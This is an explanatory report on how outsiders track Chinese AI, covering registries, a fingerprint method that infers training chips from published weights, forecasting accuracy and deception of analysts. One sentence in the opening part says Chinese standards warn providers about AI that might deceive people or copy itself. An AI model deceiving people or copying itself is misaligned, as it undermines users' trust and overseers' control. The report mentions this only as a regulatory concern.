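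The monitor could reveal that a company is preparing a new service or a developer has entered a new market. It can't show how capable a model is, because the regulator keeps the detailed security assessments and the public entries are short. Models that a company or the military uses only internally don't have to appear. The lawyer also acknowledges that each new batch might add little, that the government could publish less, and that court work could interrupt the series. With only one person reading the filings, nobody would routinely catch a mistranslation.

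The technical standards behind the registry reveal some of what concerns officials, since they already include warnings to providers about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Chinese test results could reveal more, but they often leave out the most useful detail. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes safety tests that the government institute CAICT ran on 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in 2025. CAICT rated nine medium risk, but it anonymized most of the results, so readers can't match them to particular models.

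Procurement notices can point to projects that never appear in the registry. For example, contracts show that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented H200 servers, which suggests that a university with military ties was training or running sizable models. Outsiders can't tell from the contracts what the models were for or whether they worked.

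## Can a published model reveal which chips it was made on?

Outsiders can use a model's published weights to learn about more than its capabilities. In November 2026, a small research group used published weights to check a US official's allegation about DeepSeek's chips.

### The allegations

In December 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars Nvidia from shipping to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centers in countries that could lawfully buy them, and after passing inspection there, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment, according to China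 Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports a similar claim, made in February 2026 by an unnamed senior Trump administration official. The official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells that were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal their use. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again didn't respond.

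Reuters called this the US government's confirmation that DeepSeek had used the chips. But under the Admiralty code, the Reuters report doesn't confirm The Information's, because readers couldn't tell whether the official had separate evidence or had relied on the same people as The Information.

When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* could conclude only that the model "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs". Those could have been Blackwells or chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek had bought lawfully.

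Moonshot faced a similar accusation in July. The US government said the company had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Why starting values depend on the chip

Before training begins, every weight in a model needs a starting value. The developer's software generates these values with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed. The values look random, but the same seed always produces the same ones.

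A chip fills in billions of weights by dividing the job among many parallel threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, set by the seed, and positions go to the threads in rotation. A chip with more threads therefore puts the same numbers in different places.

The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. In *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, Owen (2026) explains that PyTorch, a common software package for building AI models, uses 2,048 threads per unit for large jobs.

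| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

To see how an analyst could use this, imagine a model with nine weights, each a single digit, and chips with either three or four threads. With seed 1, the threads have these lists:

- Thread A: 7, 2, 9
- Thread B: 4, 1, 6
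- Thread C: 8, 3, 5
- Thread D: 0, 5, 2

On a chip with three threads, threads A, B and C fill the first three positions and A then fills the fourth, so the fourth weight is 2. On a chip with four threads, thread D fills the fourth position, so the fourth weight is 0.

Training then changes most of the weights. Suppose only the fourth, sixth and ninth keep their starting values, which are 0, 1 and 9. The analyst doesn't know the seed or the chip, so they try every combination:

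| Seed | Threads | Starting values | Fourth, sixth and ninth | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 4 8 2 1 3 9 6 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 4 8 0 2 1 3 5 9 | 0, 1, 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 6 2 8 0 7 1 4 9 | 8, 7, 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 6 2 5 8 0 7 4 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 0 |

Seed 1 with four threads fits best, so the model probably started on the chip with four threads. A wrong combination would match all three digits by chance only once in 1,000 tries. A false match is therefore unlikely among four combinations, but a search through 6 trillion would produce about 6 billion false matches, so a real search needs far more surviving evidence than three digits.

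### How traces survive training

Some weights in a real model hardly change during training. For example, a model may have weights for words that never appeared in its training text, and these stay almost exactly at their starting values. According to Owen, most other weights keep only a faint statistical relationship to their starting values, which an analyst can detect by combining a large number of weights.

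Other research supports the claim that a seed leaves lasting traces. *SeedPrints* (2025) found that untrained language models favor some words over others because of their random starting weights, and that these preferences remain measurable throughout training. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra worked backward from a trained network's weights. Weights that the training data didn't affect had shrunk by one part in two million at each of 392 steps, and Astra reversed this shrinkage. On two other tasks, it found the seed after 300 million and 1.2 billion trials. These results support the claim that a seed can be recovered, but not the further claim that a thread count can identify the type of chip.

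### What the search found

On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published the nonprofit's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and thread layouts. DePue chose the best match for each model and tested it on weights the search hadn't used.

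Six models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same developers matched Hopper.

| Developer | Earlier model, matching Hopper | Newer models, matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
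| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

These six results are closer to five separate findings, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more training. V4-Flash matched the chips with 148 units and V4-Pro matched those with 152, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to two kinds of Blackwell system.

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Their developers may still have used banned chips, because the H800, which was once lawful to sell to China, has the same number of units as the banned H100. The method therefore can't tell a lawful Hopper chip from a smuggled one.

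### Could the matches be a mistake?

The matches are much too strong to be luck. DePue measured them in sigma, a unit based on the typical size of random variation. In a search this large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test reached 20.

A high sigma doesn't rule out a wrong assumption, such as the assumption that only Blackwell chips produce these layouts. Tests on models and chips with known answers are more useful for checking that. Developers had disclosed the hardware for 24 of the models DePue examined, and the method gave the correct answer for all of them. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the 152-unit layout and was trained partly on GB200s. But 24 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, and developers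 who disclose their chips may differ from those who don't.

DePue also ran the recovered seeds on real chips, as the Russian technology site SecurityLab described in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну* (2026). On a B300, standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting values almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training. DePue didn't confirm the other four models on physical chips.

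The one alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X, which an operator can configure to use 148 or 152 units. Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations involved. Of the 377 values in V4-Flash where the results differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those too, because the developer would have had to configure a whole cluster unusually. The MI300X also needs a US license for export to China, so even this explanation would involve restricted chips.

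### How much of the allegation does this support?

The claims about DeepSeek have several parts, and the fingerprint supports only some of them.

| Claim about DeepSeek | Evidence from the weights |
|---|---|
| It had access to Blackwell chips | Very strong |
| It trained V4 on them | Good, but indirect |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | None |
| Someone smuggled them into China | None |
| It would remove technical indicators of the chips | These traces were still there |

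The second claim is indirect because the traces come from when a developer creates a model's starting values, and the developer could then train the model on a different type of chip. The 24 known cases suggest that this is uncommon, since the chips developers said they had used matched the ones their models started on. But developers do sometimes mix hardware. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code come from a model that started on Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

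The surviving traces show that DeepSeek hadn't removed everything an outsider could use. The last claim could still be true, because the official may have had other technical indicators in mind.

The main alternative to smuggling is remote access, and the weights would look the same if DeepSeek had rented Blackwells abroad. According to China Money Network, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said this summer that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance to use.

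The fingerprint can still raise the probability of smuggling without distinguishing it from renting. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 40% chance that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, a 30% chance that it used rented ones and a 30% chance that it used none. If the fingerprint rules out the last possibility, the other two rise in proportion, to about 57% and 43%. Someone who had already assumed that DeepSeek used Blackwells would have no reason to change their estimate for smuggling.

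Renting can break US rules too, depending on who owns and uses the chips, but all six models came out before the stricter rules of November 2026. DePue doesn't claim to have shown that anyone broke the law.

### How many chips did the models need?

DePue also estimated the size of each training run:

Number of chips = 6 × active weights × training tokens ÷ (chip speed × 35% × training time)

Active weights are those the model uses for each token, or piece of text. The 35% is the assumed share of a chip's peak speed that a developer gets in practice, and DePue assumed that most runs took two to three months. The formula gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had disclosed using 2,048.

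The estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, but the number could be as low as 750 or as high as 6,000. According to Owen, DePue has little confidence in these numbers. They may also have changed since publication. Four days after the report came out, SecurityLab gave DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 as about 4,500 chips, but the report now lists 2,000 to 3,000.

The highest estimates for the five runs total only 27,000 chips. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does, that is roughly 68,000 H100e, or about 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. The fingerprints are therefore much better evidence that Chinese developers can get Blackwells than of how many they have smuggled or rented.

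### The response so far

DePue published code and samples of the weights so others could repeat some of the tests. Checking a match is much easier than finding one, because a researcher who knows the seed needs only one suitable chip and doesn't have to search trillions of combinations. As of November 16, though, SecurityLab reported that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings.

Some accounts of the work went further than the evidence. DePue's own post on X called it "conclusive forensic evidence" that the developers had built their newest models on Blackwells, a stronger claim about training than the report makes. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quoted the post but called the evidence circumstantial. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* said the models had been trained on banned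 chips, without mentioning that the traces date from before training.

The four Chinese developers don't seem to have answered the report publicly. They could settle part of the question by naming their hardware, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did for earlier models. Nvidia once called the smuggling story far-fetched, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has now admitted that its chips are still reaching China, according to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026). His admission was general and doesn't show how DeepSeek got its Blackwells.

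### Which models can outsiders check?

The method works only on published weights. Outsiders can study a closed model's answers, but these depend on the chips running it now, which may not be the ones it was trained on. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* describes a way to identify the chips running a model. It distinguished chip types with 84% to 100% accuracy when given access to the weights, but was at most about three times as accurate as guessing without them.

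Developers could also remove the traces or avoid leaving them, and they now have a reason to. If a future Chinese model shows no trace of Blackwell chips, that will be weak evidence that its developer didn't use them.

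## Do crowds of forecasters judge AI progress better than experts?

When public evidence doesn't settle a question, an organizer can ask many people for a probability and combine their answers. Metaculus, INFER and other websites do this for public events. US intelligence agencies spent years testing this method, and researchers have since scored crowd forecasts of AI progress.

### How to score a forecast

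The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

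Suppose three people give forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% for an event that then happens:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| Mean of the three scores | about 0.097 |
| Score of the average forecast (70%) | 0.09 |

The average forecast does slightly better than the average forecaster here, but worse than the best individual. It can never do worse than the average forecaster, because the difference between the two equals the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how far apart they are.

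Organizers can sometimes improve accuracy further by pushing the average forecast toward 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. For example, a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, and squaring both numbers gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. This improves the score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't.

Extremizing makes sense when people know different things. Suppose each of the three started at 50% and then saw a separate clue, which moved their odds to 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1. Someone who knew all three clues could multiply these odds and get 14 to 1, or 93%. The average of 70% is too cautious because each person has only a third of the evidence.

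If all three forecasters read the same report, they share one clue, so multiplying their odds would count it three times. Averaging can still smooth out differences in how they interpreted the report. But if they all adopt the report's figure of 70%, the crowd scores the same as each member, and if the report is wrong, so are all of them. People who forecast Chinese chip smuggling have this problem because the main public estimates rely on the same few news investigations.

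### The intelligence agencies' tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, it chose five university and industry teams to forecast world events. The third year had 161 questions.

One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested whether training, teamwork and different ways of combining forecasts improved accuracy. Each year it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. The project won every year, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), some of whom led it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, put the project's lead over the other four teams at 35% to 72%.

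### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted messages. This became the popular claim that superforecasters beat analysts with classified information by 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what data Ignatius had seen.

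The best evidence comes from Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which only people with security clearances could use. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Over 139 questions between fall 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. If the market had averaged a Brier score of 0.20, that method would have averaged about 0.13.

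But this method combined a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers, and Good Judgment has confirmed that the comparison had no group made up only of superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project ran a market for superforecasters the following year, and the market's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the same method. That is only indirect evidence of how superforecasters alone compare with analysts, because the analysts' market wasn't part of that comparison.

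Much of the advantage also seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts. The winning method gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), two forum writers' review of the comparison, found that a market of the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Goldstein and colleagues chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

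The comparison also doesn't show how much secret information helps. Analysts chose which questions to answer in the market, and a reader of the review pointed out that a specialist on one region may have been forecasting on an unrelated topic as a break from their usual work. Nobody has published how many analysts looked up classified material before making their forecasts.

The 30% claim is therefore wrong as usually stated, but the evidence is still encouraging for open-source work. Volunteers with public information forecast about as accurately in a prediction market as people with security clearances, and more accurately when the project combined their forecasts well.

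The analysts' market also compared well with the agencies' ordinary reports. Five experienced analysts read 41 reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied for 99 events. Their estimates were off by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market. The comparison is uncertain because the people in the market had chosen to take part, according to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. The five readers may also have misjudged the probabilities, which the reports gave in words.

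A better comparison would need the agencies' own accuracy record. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies didn't systematically keep one. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies had struggled to use crowd forecasts in their analysis, despite paying for two platforms between 2010 and 2020.

### Superforecasters underestimated AI

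ACE was mostly about geopolitics, and superforecasters have done much worse on AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and other subjects. The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

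| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better but were still mostly surprised. On the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the forecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95 (lower is better), while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general was likely to get all four wrong.

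Experts may also have done better on AI because they expected fast progress in any technology they work on. In climate technology, that made them less accurate than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable energy to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but experts did so by more. Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

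Combining forecasts still helped, since the median forecast was more accurate than each group's typical member. But the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### The record since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts alongside superforecasters and the public. The project will run for three years, with monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Experts on the panel disagreed widely, and their median forecasts were well short of AI company leaders' predictions.

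Events so far have been closer to the leaders' predictions. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, checked a year and a half of forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere. He found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

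| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
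| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most people's were even lower. On FrontierMath, Todd expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it nearly reached that score more than three years early.

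Forecasts about mathematical discovery were even worse. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

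Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd's forecast for AI revenue may turn out to be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same survey was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

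Todd's ranking of the groups is useful but not very precise. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their public remarks, so the remarks have no Brier scores, and Todd had to decide which ones to count. Many of the misses share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points, although going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

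Company leaders see their own models before the public does, which gives them an advantage over other forecasters. Their optimism also helps them raise money, so their accuracy over 18 months is no reason to trust their next prediction.

A forecasting record is hard to judge if the forecasts didn't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, a yearly review written by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether that is a good result depends on how bold the forecasts were, which the count doesn't show.

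These results support a 2022 guess by technicalities and Yagudin, made with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in other subjects. They suggested recruiting AI specialists who enjoy forecasting instead of relying on generalists. The choice of generalists also matters. In Foretell, a tournament run by Georgetown's CSET, a team that included Yagudin finished with a relative Brier score four times better than a team labeled "top forecasters".

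### Forecasts about China

These records cover AI progress in general, and American models produced most of the surprises. A forecaster who predicted those surprises correctly could still be wrong about China, where progress also depends on export controls, smuggling and factories.

Some of the forecasts about China in earlier sections can be compared with later events:

| Forecast | What happened | Can it be scored? |
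|---|---|---|
| IDC and Inspur: 1,037 exaflops of AI computing in 2025 | The government reported 1,590 | Yes, it was 35% too low |
| SemiAnalysis: Huawei makes fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 | Epoch AI's estimates point to more | Only against another estimate |
| scaling01: Chinese models match Mythos Preview around March 2027 | Not yet known | Yes, if everyone uses the same index |

The low forecast for computing power fits the general pattern of underestimating AI, but the government may have changed what it counts. SemiAnalysis gave no probability, so its forecast could not be given a Brier score even if Huawei published its output.

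Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind. If "likely" means 70%, that judgment scores 0.09 if the true gap was six months and 0.49 if it was seven. Epoch AI put the average gap for 2023 to 2025 at seven months, but other methods give shorter gaps. The choice of method for measuring the gap could therefore affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does.

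An organizer can avoid this by naming the source that will settle the question. For example, the organizer could ask whether a Chinese model will hold first place on Artificial Analysis's index on January 1, 2028, rather than whether China will "catch up" by 2028, which has no agreed answer. The company could still change the index before then, as it did this year.

### AI systems as forecasters

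AI systems can now do much of this forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on yes-or-no questions. Software generates some from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In early 2026 the best AI system's Brier score was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters', and Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

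The comparison with humans is indirect because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to adjust for the different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test leaves out teamwork and updating forecasts as news arrives, two of superforecasters' main strengths. These are real differences, though the company has an interest in pointing them out because it sells superforecasts.

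Forecasters see the market's current price when they answer questions from prediction markets. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 human and AI forecasters would have scored better on these questions by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it. Much of a high score on these questions may therefore come from the market's crowd.

Metaculus compares AI with humans more directly by giving both the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26, too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus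 Cup, which is open to anyone, in late August.

A larger crowd of bots did not forecast better. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 lost to them by about 12 points. The weak bots probably made the combined forecast worse. Bots that run on the same few models and use the same news are also likely to make the same mistakes.

AI systems that make forecasts could still be very useful to trackers, who could cheaply ask them hundreds of questions about Chinese companies and update the answers every day. But systems that are good at general forecasting haven't been good at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that the top AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, just as the best humans have.

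### Forecasts need a public answer

People can score a forecast only if they can observe the outcome. Prediction markets have the same limit, because someone has to decide which traders to pay. The public will be able to tell whether Moonshot released a new model by June, but it may never learn how many smuggled chips China has today.

Forecasting a future event differs from estimating a hidden quantity because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right and can improve. Someone estimating a hidden quantity may repeat the same mistake for years. An organizer also needs past scores to decide whose forecasts to give more weight and how far to extremize the combined forecast, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. The Good Judgment Project's best method depended on both weighting and extremizing.

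Averaging estimates reduces the error only when some are too high and others too low. Suppose China has compute equal to 4 million H100s, and three analysts estimate 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 million. Their average of 2.8 million is 1.2 million too low, which is also the analysts' average error. Their close agreement might make readers more confident in the wrong number.

When a question has no definite answer, forecasters can instead predict what a panel will later believe, but readers can easily misunderstand the result. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of each scenario. But if members expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", that doesn't mean they see a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected,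 according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

It is usually better to ask about future events that would reveal something about the hidden quantity:

- Will China's official total for December 2026 exceed 3,000 exaflops?
- Will US prosecutors charge anyone in 2027 with smuggling more than $1 billion of AI chips?
- Will CAISI find by the end of 2027 that a Chinese model is less than three months behind the best American ones?

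Each of these questions will have a public answer, but the answer may be of little help with what trackers want to know. A forecaster could predict smuggling cases very well by following the Justice Department, without knowing much about the chip trade.

Trackers can also practice on numbers that will soon be published. Cambricon, for example, reports how many chips it sells each year. Before its next report, trackers could ask a crowd to estimate the number from the kinds of evidence they would use for Huawei, then see who was close and whether most people guessed too low. Epoch AI got this kind of feedback by accident when Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 count.

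Good results on such tests still wouldn't guarantee good estimates of Huawei's output or of smuggling. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to decide whose views to trust. Accuracy may carry over better from estimating Cambricon's sales to estimating Huawei's, because those two tasks are much more alike than forecasting the next three years and forecasting the next century. Nobody can check that until Huawei publishes a number.

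## How could deliberate deception mislead open-source trackers?

Trackers who never learn the true number can repeat an honest mistake for years, and someone could deliberately mislead them for just as long. Intelligence analysts divide such efforts into denial, which hides real evidence, for example by closing a database to foreigners, and deception, which plants false evidence, such as a forged shipping document.

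Deception can take two forms, according to a reader's summary of a 1981 CIA report, posted on the blog of the security expert Schneier (2016). The deceiver can add so many possibilities that analysts can't tell which is true, or can convince them of one falsehood. Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, thought the ultimate goal was to make the enemy certain, decisive and wrong.

Deception can mislead even careful analysts. Heuer (1981) concluded in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* that deception seldom fails when it exploits what its targets already believe. In 1944, for example, the Allies used dummy equipment and double agents to support the German belief that the main landing in France would come near Calais. People tend to explain away evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs, so even a leak may not expose the deception.

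### Who gains from a wrong estimate?

Almost everyone with an interest in Chinese AI could gain from an error in either direction.

| Who | Gains if China looks stronger | Gains if China looks weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Prestige and deterrence | Less pressure in the US for tighter export controls |
| Chinese companies | Customers and investors | Less attention from US enforcement officials |
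| US chip sellers | An argument that the controls have failed | Less suspicion that smugglers are getting their chips |
| US AI companies | Support for faster construction and lighter regulation | A reputation for being far ahead |
| Advocates of export controls | An argument for tightening them | Evidence that they work |
| Short sellers | Falling prices for US technology shares | Falling prices for Chinese ones |

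A source's motive doesn't show whether its figure is wrong, or in which direction. The Council on Foreign Relations argued for keeping export controls because Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, even if it made 800,000 chips. It wrongly described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, when Mizuho had forecast 700,000 in May 2025. This mistake doesn't undermine the argument, because the 5% figure already assumes 800,000 chips.

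Spreading false figures can be very profitable. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after many people misread DeepSeek's training cost. There is no public evidence that anyone spread the misreading for profit, but someone betting against Nvidia that day would have made a lot of money.

### What a possible fake does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an analyst should believe a claim after seeing a sign of it:

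New odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the claim is true ÷ chance of the sign if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the sign appears in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by four, so the claim becomes 80% likely.

Now suppose the other side wants people to believe the claim. When the claim is false and the sign would otherwise be absent, they succeed in faking it half the time. The sign then appears in 60% of false cases, the original 20% plus half of the remaining 80%. An analyst who sees the same sign now has odds of 0.8 to 0.6 that the claim is true, a probability of about 57%.

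Hiding a sign similarly makes its absence weaker evidence. Without hiding, the sign's absence would lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 20%. If the other side hides the sign in half the cases where the claim is true and the sign would have appeared, it is absent in 60% of true cases and 80% of false ones. Its absence then lowers the probability only to about 43%.

| What the analyst sees | Nobody interferes | The other side succeeds half the time |
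|---|---|---|
| The sign | 80% | 57%, if they fake it |
| No sign | 20% | 43%, if they hide it |

Analysts who don't allow for interference remain 80% sure of something that is only 57% likely. Those who do allow for it learn less from the evidence, but they aren't fooled. The "half the time" figure is invented. For a real sign, analysts have to judge how often someone would want to fake it and be able to.

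### China's missing supercomputers

The clearest case of denial concerns supercomputers. The Top500 list ranks them twice a year by how fast they solve a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic, and owners choose whether to submit their machines. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said a place in the top ten had been a national "trophy", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

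China then stopped submitting its fastest machines. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates this to around 2021, after the US had put several Chinese supercomputing organizations on its trade blacklist. But insideHPC (2025) gives 2017, and a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they weren't allowed to submit. A scientist involved told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that worsening relations with the US were the reason. According to insideHPC, most outside observers thought China feared that revealing its machines would bring more sanctions.

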